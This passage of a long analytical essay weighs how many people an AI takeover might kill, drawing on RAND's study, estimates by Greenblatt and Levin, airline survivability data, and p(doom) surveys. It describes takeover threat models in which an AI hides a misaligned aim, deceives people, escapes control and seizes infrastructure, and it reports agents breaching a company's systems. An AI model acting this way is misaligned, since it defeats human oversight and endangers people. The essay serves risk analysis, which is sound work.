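- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and do not discover what it is doing;
- the ability to keep operating without humans to maintain it.

They argue that an AI missing any one of these would fail, but they think it plausible that someone could build one with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

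Čapek's robots fail the last requirement as a species, although they kill nearly everyone. They can run the mines and railways but can't reproduce. Today's AI systems would be far worse off. Power stations need fuel and repairs, and without workers most would stop within weeks. Even if the electricity stayed on, the chips would slowly fail. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) records 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 processors, with processor problems causing almost 60% of them. If every such problem destroyed a chip and nobody replaced it, about 10% of the chips would be lost each year, leaving only 12% after twenty years. The true rate would be lower, because engineers can fix many faults with a restart, but an AI would eventually need its own chip industry.

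Whether the need for human maintainers would deter an AI from killing everyone depends on its motive. An AI that killed people to gain land or safety would defeat its own purpose if it then broke down. One whose only aim was to kill humans might not mind breaking down, but it would still have to keep working until it had killed the last isolated communities. Both would do better to wait for automation, as Consensus-1 and Sable do. The need for maintainers therefore protects people at present. They can measure how much of that protection remains by finding out which power stations, mines and chip factories could run without human workers.

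An AI that ran a civilisation would already control its physical systems. It would also have less need for deception, because people who discovered a plan to kill them might have no way to interfere. Most of the obstacles to extinction that RAND lists separately would then be gone, and people's safety would depend largely on whether the AI wanted them dead.

### How far the RAND findings reach

RAND's researchers did not estimate how likely an AI is to have that aim, so their report gives no probability of extinction. They also considered only dangers that people already understand. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect a superintelligence to invent something else, which people could no more plan for than a general in 1900 could have planned a defence against nuclear weapons. Their argument is a reasonable caution against treating the list of three threats as complete, but it is not evidence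 that a more effective weapon exists, and it is very hard to test because it relies on unknown inventions.

The three threats also leave out waste heat, a danger from technology that is already familiar. The report says that extinction would not be plausible in its scenarios unless someone intended it, and Vermeer writes that none of them could happen by accident. That may be true of nuclear war, disease and the industrial gases, but an AI could unintentionally make the planet uninhabitable with waste heat if it expanded its industry without caring what happened to people.

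An AI that had to surprise a watchful world might have only one chance to exterminate humanity, because the survivors would then try to destroy it. A commenter on Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that an AI already in control would not need to hurry, because people would probably never regain power. If it failed to reach an island this year, it could try again in fifty years. It could also order some people to kill others, as governments have done in past genocides, so it would not necessarily need advanced weapons.

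The commenter is right that lasting control would remove much of the difficulty, but an AI that secure would also have less reason to kill. It would pursue the last islanders only if it wanted them dead as an end in itself, or cared so little about them that the slightest inconvenience was reason enough.

RAND's title also sets a strict test, because a disaster that left 820,000 people alive would not count as extinction, though it would end every country on Earth. Vermeer does not argue for halting AI development, because he thinks people should not give up its benefits to avoid such an uncertain catastrophe. He recommends having fewer nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, monitoring more carefully for pandemics and investing in AI safety research. Most of these measures would also help against a human attacker. Monitoring would help against an AI only if people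 could read the instruments without asking the AI what they showed.

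## Would a takeover kill few people, many or all?

RAND's researchers asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not how many people an AI takeover would kill. Ryan Greenblatt expects a takeover to kill about 50% of people, on average. John Clark Levin, a researcher who writes about the future of AI, expects it to kill 89%.

They also disagree about which death tolls make up those averages. An average of 50% could mean that every takeover kills four billion people, or that half of takeovers kill everyone and the other half kill nobody. Greenblatt's estimate includes many outcomes between killing nobody and killing everyone, while Levin thinks such outcomes are rare.

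### How Greenblatt reaches 50%

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt assumes that misaligned AIs have already seized effectively all power. He defines death broadly, to include unwanted brain copying and forced changes that a person would consider as bad as dying, such as rewiring their brain to approve of everything the AIs do. He defines extinction as the takeover causing every human to die, in this sense, within 300 years. An AI that secretly made everyone infertile would therefore cause extinction even if it never attacked anybody.

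He estimates the danger from each of three causes:

| Cause of death | Chance that it kills everyone | Deaths more generally |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| A wish to kill or alter people | 4% | 8% chance that many people die |
| The takeover itself | 5% | about 25% of people die on average |

The figures for the takeover itself apply only if industrial expansion does not kill everyone. The chances of extinction from the three causes add up to 24%, or 22% if the causes are independent, and Greenblatt rounds this to about 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, he expects 35% of people to die. The average share of people killed is therefore 25% + (75% × 35%), or about 51%.

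Greenblatt does not show how he gets the 35%, but his other figures give roughly the same result. They imply that, if humanity avoids extinction, industry kills about 16% of people on average, the takeover itself about 21% and hostile AI perhaps 3%. If these dangers are independent, the share who die is 1 − (0.84 × 0.79 × 0.97), or about 36%.

The result depends heavily on Greenblatt's guess that there is an 85% chance the AIs have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. He also gives a 20% chance that a slight motive is not enough, which leaves a 68% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that the motive exists and saves people from industrial expansion. He raises this to about 75% because some AIs might care a great deal about people or not want to expand quickly. One commenter finds the reasoning sensible but puts the chance that AIs would care even slightly at no more than 10 to 15%. At 15%, a slight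 motive would save people in only 12% of takeovers, and industry could kill most people in nearly all the others.

In a later comment, Greenblatt gives a 35% chance that AIs would care enough for their own reasons and a 75% chance that trade would give them a sufficient incentive, provided they care about such trade. If these were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − (0.65 × 0.25), or 84%, almost exactly his original guess. But he agrees that they are correlated, since both depend partly on how common kindness is among intelligent beings, so 84% is probably too high. He has become more pessimistic, and now puts the chance that industry kills more than half of humanity at about 35%, and the chance of something like extinction at about 25%. If the 25% is for industry alone, the total chance of extinction rises to about a third.

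Greenblatt describes his work as "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic, and he was sorry when a forum featured them instead of something better. One reader doubted that anyone knows enough to put a number on the question. That is a fair criticism of the final 50%, which is not a measurement. The breakdown is more useful because critics can identify the guess they reject and work out how much it affects the result.

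### Why Levin expects few deaths or nearly total death

Levin argues that if an AI's industry were about to boil the oceans, people would resist desperately. Either they would defeat the AI before it became too strong, or it would exterminate them to end the threat. He thinks billions would die while the rest survived only if the AI cared just enough about people to disempower them without killing them, but too little to mind killing billions as a side effect.

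This is a good argument about a single AI that people can still seriously threaten. A stronger AI could disarm the resistance and confine the survivors, so it would not need to exterminate them. If several AIs shared power, each might prefer people to live, but their race to expand could ruin the climate before they agreed to stop.

A weaker AI might also stop killing once it was safe. Greenblatt asks whether killing 90% of people would improve an AI's chances much more than killing 30%. If the main threats were armies and rival AI laboratories, killing most other people would gain it little. He adds that human coups usually kill only a small share of the population. Commenters on the Redwood Research notes object that coup leaders fear foreign sanctions and want people to rule, while an AI may have neither reason for restraint. They are right that coups are a poor guide, but an AI could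 still decide that further killing was not worth the effort.

Levin also expects people's defences to hold for a while and then fail suddenly. Hospitals keep deaths down in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, and then deaths can rise more than tenfold. An army can protect civilians from massacre until it loses.

But when a defence fails, people face the full danger, which may still kill far fewer than all of them. Medieval Europe had no effective treatment for the Black Death, which probably killed between a third and a half of the population. The Nazis murdered about two-thirds of Europe's Jews, and many of the others survived because Allied armies defeated Germany. No army would rescue people from an AI that held all power, so Levin's argument is much stronger for deliberate extermination than for disease or hunger.

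He adds that destructive power tends to grow beyond what is needed. Within a few decades of Hiroshima, people could destroy a city centre tens of thousands of times over, and he sees no clear reason a superintelligence couldn't gain the power to kill far more people than exist.

Nuclear war is an awkward example for him, though, because it would probably kill an intermediate share of humanity. Greenblatt guesses that a large exchange would kill less than 25% of people. Lili Xia and colleagues estimate more than five billion deaths, which is over 60%. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes thinks starting a nuclear war might be an AI's quickest route to power if it had enough robots and factories left to rebuild, especially if it feared a rival AI would act first.

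### An AI that acts irrationally

Finally, Levin argues that AI may not carefully weigh what it would lose by killing people. He says that when today's systems defy humans, they have usually lapsed into a hallucinating, psychotic or openly malicious character. A future AI might run a physics experiment whose results overturn its whole picture of the world, then try to kill everyone despite great risk to itself.

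This is a useful warning against relying on an AI to notice how few resources sparing people would take, but the evidence is mixed. In 2026, agents with a misaligned goal pursued it competently enough to breach the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

An irrational AI might also attack too early and fail because it lacked the sense to wait. Even a rational AI might gamble on a poor plan if it expected its makers to replace it soon. Either attempt could serve as a "warning shot", a disaster or near-disaster that frightens people as much as the attacks of 11 September 2001 did. Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions* (2026) gives a 50% chance of a warning shot before people lose the ability to stop AI.

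Alexander thinks people will probably be slow to put erratic AI in charge of dangerous systems, which would make a warning shot less likely. A civilisation run by AI would already have put AI in charge of them, and an irrational AI could kill many people before anyone stopped it. But killing the last isolated survivors would take long and careful planning, so irrationality is a better reason to expect disasters of every size than to expect extinction.

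### Air crashes as a test

Levin calls killing about half of humanity a "narrow target" because he thinks few combinations of ability and intention would lead an AI to do it. He compares this loosely to airliner accidents. Most accidents kill nobody. Of those that do kill someone, he says, roughly half kill everyone on board and few kill a share like 35% or 50%, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles produces forces that kill about half the passengers.

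He is largely right about the accidents. The NTSB's *Survivability of Accidents Involving Part 121 U.S. Air Carrier Operations* (2001), a report by the American accident investigation board, covers 568 airline accidents from 1983 to 2000. It also looks separately at 26 serious ones, which involved fire, at least one death or serious injury, and major damage to the aircraft:

| Share of people on board who survived | All accidents | Serious accidents |
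|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 34 | 9 |
| 21–40% | 1 | 1 |
| 41–60% | 2 | 1 |
| 61–80% | 3 | 3 |
| 81–100% | 528 | 12 |

Only 71 of the 568 accidents killed anyone on board. Of those, 34 killed at least 80% of the people on board, 31 killed less than 20%, and six fell in between. Levin slightly overstates how often everyone dies, at least in the serious accidents. Of the 19 serious accidents that killed somebody, six killed everyone and two left a single survivor.

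More recent figures show much the same pattern. The *Safety Report* (2026) from IATA, the airlines' trade association, counts 51 accidents in 2025, eight of them fatal. Ekman and Debacker (2018), in *Survivability of occupants in commercial passenger aircraft accidents*, studied 2,100 accidents worldwide between 1990 and 2014. They found an average survival rate of 86.3%, which rises to 95.6% when accidents that killed everyone on board are excluded. The accidents with no survivors therefore account for about 70% of the average death rate.

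But the pattern depends on how people die. *Exit-locating Devices, Aircraft Structural Strengthening and Improved Crew Drills* (Koenig, 1997) describes a British study of 344 fatal aircraft accidents that at least one person survived or might have survived. The death rates clustered at low, middle and high values. No accident without fire or a landing in water had a death rate between 34% and 87%. Intermediate rates were more common when people needed time to escape from fire or water. The study left out accidents that nobody could have survived, so it understates how often everyone dies, but this doesn't explain the cluster in the middle.

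In a 1992 crash at LaGuardia Airport in New York, for example, 24 of the 51 people on board survived, according to the NTSB. Nine died from the impact, two from fire and 16 from other causes, including drowning.

A sudden attack with a perfect weapon might resemble a plane's impact, in which almost everyone lives or almost everyone dies. Hunger after a power failure is more like a cabin fire, because survival depends on how long people can hold out and how soon help arrives. Levin's all-or-nothing pattern is therefore plausible for deliberate extinction but much less so for isolation or a slow loss of farmland.

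Humanity is also spread over several continents, unlike passengers on one aircraft. Suppose that people live in ten regions of equal size, and that each region has an independent 50% chance of losing everyone and otherwise loses nobody. The chance that all ten regions have the same fate is only 2 in 1,024, so the death toll would almost always be between none and all. Levin's pattern would be more likely if one AI ran all the regions or attacked them all at once, because their fates would no longer be independent. A civilisation that gave its whole economy to a single AI would expose everyone to that shared risk.

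### Which takeovers the 89% includes

Levin gives these chances for what happens with superintelligence:

- 29% that everyone dies, or that only a tiny fraction of people survive, under total control in zoo-like conditions;
- 8% that it kills more than 1% but less than 99% of people;
- 63% that it kills less than 1%.

He then says this comes to around 89% expected deaths if a takeover happens. He doesn't show the calculation, but the figure follows if he leaves out the entire 63% and assumes that, on average, half of people die in the middle group. The first two groups make up 37% of all outcomes, and the average death rate within them is (29 + 8 × 0.5)/37, or 89%.

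If this reconstruction is right, Levin counts no takeover in which fewer than 1% of people die. Greenblatt's definition would include such a takeover, as long as the AIs had not gained their power by trade. The next table shows how Levin's average would change if some of his 63% were takeovers of this kind, treating their death toll as zero:

| Share of the 63% that are takeovers | Average share of people killed in a takeover |
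|---|---|
| None | 89% |
| A quarter | 63% |
| Half | 48% |
| All | 33% |

Part of the gap between 50% and 89% may therefore come from what each writer counts as a takeover. The gap would disappear if nearly half of Levin's mild outcomes were takeovers. This is an inference from his arithmetic, because he does not say what the 63% contains. Much of it is presumably AI that stays under human control or serves people well, which neither writer would count as a takeover.

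Levin and Greenblatt would probably expect different patterns of deaths even with the same average. If half of the 63% were takeovers, Levin's figures would imply that 42% of takeovers kill everyone or almost everyone, 46% kill hardly anyone and 12% fall in between. Greenblatt expects industry alone to kill a large share of people, but not everyone, in about 10% of takeovers, and the takeover itself could do so in many more.

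The categories don't match exactly either. Levin's first group includes outcomes with a few survivors, which Greenblatt would not count as extinction. The "less than 1%" category could still include tens of millions of deaths, since 1% of humanity is 82 million people, about as many as died in the Second World War.

Greenblatt's estimate of partial death tolls seems more reasonable, since war and famine could easily kill a tenth or half of humanity. Levin reasonably doubts that the deaths would stop there, because an AI that had killed billions of people might regard the survivors as a threat. But neither writer has strong evidence for a particular percentage.

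### Would the answer change any decision?

Greenblatt and Levin both think their disagreement should change few decisions. Greenblatt says people should not act very differently if they expect a takeover to kill 25% of humanity instead of 90%, or if they put the chance of extinction at 10% instead of 90%, because they would lose control of their future either way.

Whether a takeover would kill half of humanity or 89% should make little difference to a decision to switch off an AI. Suppose that disconnecting the AI would kill 10 million people and have a 50% chance of preventing a takeover. If a takeover would kill half of humanity, disconnection would save lives on average when the chance of a takeover was above about 0.5%. If it would kill 89%, the threshold would be about 0.3%. No government could estimate the chance of a takeover precisely enough to distinguish between those thresholds.

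People planning refuges and food stores have more reason to disagree, because their work helps only if a disaster leaves survivors. Suppose good preparation would save a tenth of the people who would otherwise die in takeovers that stop short of extinction or near-extinction. That would be about 215 million lives per takeover on average by Greenblatt's figures, or about 89 million by Levin's 89% calculation. Either figure would justify serious preparation unless a takeover were extremely unlikely.

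Someone who expects to die of old age within twenty years might care more about whether a takeover would kill them. If it would probably spare them and give them access to better medicine, they might prefer that risk to a long pause in AI development. If it would almost certainly kill them, the pause would look much better. This view is coherent for someone concerned only with their own survival, but it ignores everyone else's loss of control.

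The difference also matters for honest public warnings. A takeover that spared half of humanity would make the title of Yudkowsky and Soares' book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, false. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reports that a similar claim caused a public row in September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, supported him and wrote that "AI could kill all humans".

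Hubinger also put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. If all of that risk came from takeovers, and a quarter of takeovers caused extinction, as Greenblatt estimates, the chance of a takeover would have to be more than 40%. If 29 of every 37 takeovers killed everyone or almost everyone, as in Levin's figures, it would have to be more than about 13%. So two people could agree on the risk of extinction even if one thought a takeover three times as likely as the other did.

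## How forecasters and risk analysts rate these outcomes

Hubinger published his 10% estimate in a social media post, without a calculation. Greenblatt and Levin explained more of their reasoning, but they also started from guesses. To find stronger evidence, researchers have asked many people for probabilities, counted how often comparable events have happened, or built scenarios to test whether an outcome is possible.

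A survey shows what a group of people believe, and they may all be wrong. A count of past events gives a starting rate, if the events are comparable. A scenario like those RAND examined can show that an outcome is possible, but many possible outcomes never happen, so a scenario gives no probability by itself.

### What people mean by p(doom)

In the AI industry, a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe is called their "p(doom)". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports that some people use the term only for human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put his at 99.99%, and Elon Musk has put his at about 20%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the technology behind modern AI, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

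Paul Christiano's estimates of AI risk depend heavily on how "doom" is defined. In *My views on "doom"* (2023), he gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that most people would die within those ten years, from any cause, at 20%. None of these is an estimate of extinction, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his 46% just after a survey result that it calls "extinction risk".

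Toby Ord's estimate has changed meaning in a similar way. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports it as a one-in-six chance of human extinction by 2100, but Ord was estimating existential catastrophe over the next century, which also includes permanent collapse or tyranny. The same paper reports that users of the forecasting site Metaculus put extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% as of March 2026, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. Ord is probably more pessimistic than they are, but part of the gap comes from the different definitions.

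Adding "or severe disempowerment" to a question about extinction can't lower the correct answer, because every extinction still counts. It should raise the answer by the probability that people lose power but survive. If Greenblatt and Levin both gave 10% for the combined outcome, and all of it came from takeovers, a survey with only the combined question would record the same answer from both, even though their figures would imply chances of extinction of about 2.5% and 8%.

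### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, tried to make such estimates more careful by having people argue about them. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters. Rose Hadshar and the Institute report that 89 were experts and 80 were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. Participants first forecast alone and then discussed their forecasts in teams, with rewards for accuracy and for persuading others.

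The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction meant a world population below 5,000, so a few thousand survivors on an island would still have counted as extinction. Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)* gives the median estimates for extinction caused by AI by 2100 as 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. For an AI catastrophe, the medians were about 12% and 2%, and months of discussion barely narrowed the gap between the groups.

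Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolve within a year or two, but they have since done badly even on questions of that kind about AI. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to AI advances that later happened, while experts gave 24.6%.

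This is a good reason to trust the superforecasters less about how fast AI will improve. It is a weaker reason to accept the experts' estimate of extinction, because extinction also depends on what goals AI systems will have and whether people can stop them. The Institute found no clear relationship between the forecasters' short-term accuracy and their long-term fears. The experts may also have chosen their field because they were already worried about it.

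The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI risk. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other. But when the question covered the next thousand years and also counted a large fall in population or very low well-being, the worried group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was about 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI would do serious harm, and how serious it would be.

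### Newer surveys

AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people in 2023. In one version of a question, they asked how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered that version, and their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%.

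The project asked again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. It invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses, received 2,052 responses and kept 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The median doubled to 10%, but the mean rose only to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers like 5% or 10%, so a modest change in opinion can double the median. The answers also predate nearly two years of rapid progress, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

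Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that asking about extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader replies that misunderstandings of its methods have made the results look less robust than they are. Respondents could answer zero, so the wording can't fully explain the results, but it clearly has a large effect. The 2024 respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance of automating every *occupation* only by 2098.

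People's estimates also depend on the units they are asked to use. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the Institute's research director describes its survey of the public. Respondents asked for a percentage gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100. Others were asked for odds, with familiar rare events such as lightning strikes for comparison, and gave a median of about one in 15 million. Most respondents evidently had no settled probability in mind.

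Since 2025 the Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which makes new forecasts about once a month. In 2025 the panel had 339 experts from industry, universities and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). In May and June 2026, the Institute asked the panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed over a tenth of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the experts' median forecasts for two possible futures. AI in 2030 is a capable assistant if progress is slow, and can match or beat the best humans at mental and physical tasks if progress is rapid.

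| Catastrophe caused by AI | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

An overall estimate also depends on how likely rapid progress is. If rapid progress had a 30% chance, and every other future carried the same 2% risk as slow progress, the risk by 2100 would be (0.3 × 10%) + (0.7 × 2%) = 4.4%. Quoting the 10% alone would overstate the risk the experts expect unless rapid progress were certain. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5% of the experts nonetheless expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years.

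In one early question, the Institute asked panellists what share of the panel would later agree that progress had been rapid, but it reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress. A panellist could expect 30% of the panel to call progress rapid without thinking that rapid progress has a 30% chance. The Institute corrected its report and its post *Introducing LEAP* after a reader pointed out the error.

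The main results look like this when set side by side:

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no date | 10% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100, if progress is slow | 2% |
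| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100, if progress is rapid | 10% |

Nearly every row in the table covers different people or a different event, so the range from 0.38% to 10% doesn't show that fear has risen. Only the two surveys of AI researchers are similar enough to reveal a trend. Researchers gave a higher number for "extinction or severe disempowerment" than the tournament's experts gave for extinction alone, and the different wording may explain only part of that gap.

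### Lower thresholds and selected samples

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) set a much lower threshold and produced more alarming headlines. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer, see a summary of the group's answers and reconsider. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual.

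In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or a vast intangible harm such as the collapse of privacy. Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion in damage and killed fewer than 2,000 people, so an AI disaster on that scale would qualify. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) nevertheless described one result as a 20% chance that AI would acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do mass harm that "could kill millions". The MIT study is useful evidence that experts expect serious trouble soon, but it provides very little evidence about whether a civilisation would survive it.

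Some survey results reflect who was asked more than they reflect the risk from AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk* found that the median audience member at a public Harvard event on the dangers of AI chose 40–60% beforehand. People who worry about extinction are more likely to attend such an event. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models. Kauk warns that the models probably echo their training data, including published surveys of experts, so their agreement with the researchers adds no independent support.

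Better-informed respondents might not agree either. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to basic AI safety ideas. Only about a fifth had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to seek resources and avoid shutdown. Field's respondents fell roughly into two camps. One saw AI as a tool that people control and the other saw it as an agent that people might not control, so hardly anyone in either camp believes the average estimate across both.

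### The warnings of September 2026

The warnings from Anthropic researchers, reproduced in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), got far more attention than any survey. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned, wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hubinger agreed, adding that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads the company's work on supervising AI that is hard for people to check, said that developers believe AI could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" within a few years, and that senior staff are generally the most worried.

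Hubinger was speaking for himself, and Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that he considers the risk from present models low. Christiano warned of something broader than extinction. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". A takeover that left a million people alive would fit Christiano's warning but not Hubinger's forecast.

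Critics say that AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that favours them, but this doesn't fit Coxon very well, since he had left and was accusing the companies of recklessness. The researchers have also seen models that the public hasn't. But sincerity and inside knowledge don't make someone good at estimating the chance of an unprecedented event. Other insiders have given very different figures. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites an estimate of about 50%, with no date, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a reported 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI if nobody regulates or slows AI.

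Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the risk at 10–20%, but he also told CNN that anyone who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that he told the BBC that September that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable, although "nobody knows how to estimate it". These remarks are consistent, because a guess can be a reasonable summary of someone's uncertainty. Hinton's guess shows that he doesn't regard the danger as remote, but we can't use it to judge whether 10% is closer to the truth than 2%.

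### Comparing AI with past events

Forecasters often begin with a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar cases. Nobody has ever met a superhuman AI, so the difficulty is deciding what counts as similar. In 2023 Zachary Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried several comparisons at once. For each, he estimated how often the event in question led to extinction, or what share of the available resources the newcomer came to control. These are some of his averages over fifty years:

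| Comparison | Extinction | Control of resources or transformation of society |
|---|---|---|
| A much more intelligent species appears | 6.7% | 6% |
| Asteroids, supernovas and other known threats | 0.005% | – |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% | 13.7% |
| Governments and companies | – | 20% |

Freitas-Groff combined the comparisons in different ways and put the average chance of extinction by 2070 at between 0.03% and 4%. He put AI's expected share of the resources that people now control at 16–26%. He concludes that the danger is too large to dismiss as far-fetched, but that most comparisons don't imply that doom is more likely than not.

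The estimate from inventions depends heavily on how many are counted as threatening. No invention has yet caused human extinction, but it would be rash to conclude that the rate is exactly zero. Freitas-Groff therefore uses a standard statistical correction that amounts to adding half an extinction and half a survival to the record. After *n* threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimated chance that the next one causes extinction is 0.5/(*n* + 1). That is 0.6% with 81 threatening inventions and about 6% with only seven. The record also could not include an extinction, because nobody would be left to count it.

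The gap between the figures for control and extinction is the most useful result for judging how a collapse might happen, but it isn't very reliable. The two figures were about the same in the comparison with species that greatly outdid others. The gap comes from the comparisons with inventions, automation, and governments and companies, which are poor matches for a takeover. For example, governments control a large share of the world's resources today, but voters can still replace many of them. Freitas-Groff notes that AI control could even increase what humanity is able to achieve.

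Freitas-Groff calls the work rough, and it contains at least one error. For one measure of AI's share of the economy, he gives an average of 30.5%, which is impossible because the lowest figure is 34.3%. Critics also object more generally that each side will choose the comparison that suits it, which they call "reference-class tennis". Freitas-Groff answers that the exercise at least shows which comparison a person's forecast relies on. Someone who expects extinction has to rely on what humans did to other animals. Large animals disappeared from several continents after people arrived, and in the worst case he includes, two-thirds of them died out. Unlike those animals, however, people are building the systems that might threaten them, and can inspect and retrain them.

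### Why a good story seems likely

Scenarios make abstract dangers easier to think about, but they also distort judgement. In *Extensional versus intuitive reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe asking one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in the coming year. They asked a second group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two powers would break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, about 0.5% against 0.1%, although relations break off in every case where both events happen.

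This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy. The invasion supplied a reason for the rupture, so the longer story was easier to believe. Something similar may have happened in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Some researchers, chosen at random, estimated the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment from "human inability to control" advanced AI. Their median was 10%, compared with 5% for the same outcome from AI advances of any kind, even though losing control is only one way AI could cause it.

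A detailed plot should therefore make readers more cautious. Suppose a takeover story has five steps: the AI acquires the wrong aim, hides it, escapes its makers' control, gains command of the power grid and defeats every attempt to remove it. If each step has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the whole story has only about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of coming true.

Joe Carlsmith used this method in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He multiplied six probabilities and got about 5%. The first was a 65% chance that suitably powerful AI would arrive by 2070, and the last was a 95% chance that humanity's disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. He later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Small changes to each probability can change the product a lot. If each of the five steps above had a 90% chance instead of 80%, the total would be 59%.

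But multiplying the probabilities of the steps in one story gives only the chance of that story, and people could lose control in many other ways. If there were three independent routes, each with a 33% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. The routes would probably not be independent, since several would need an AI that had the wrong aim and had managed to hide it. If all three shared those two steps and only their last three steps were independent, the total would be 0.64 × (1 − 0.488³), or about 57%. It is therefore a mistake to dismiss AI risk because the plot of *AI 2027* is unlikely, and also a mistake to believe that plot because it is vivid.

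The same arithmetic applies to whether AI could kill everyone with a disease. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, compares designing a virus to building with Lego without instructions. The temperature, order and surroundings must all be right, and one misplaced piece ruins the model. This is a good reason to expect any single attempt to fail. But if each attempt had a 1% chance of success, an AI that could make a hundred independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. It would have to make them without anyone noticing, which would be far easier in a society where AI ran the laboratories.

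Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects in the same article that scientific claims must be falsifiable, meaning that some observation could prove them wrong. "AI could kill everyone" is hard to refute because a year without a disaster doesn't rule out one the next year. Adding detail to a scenario makes it less likely to come true as written, but it also gives people claims they can check, such as whether an AI can run a biological laboratory without help.

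### Should governments use these numbers?

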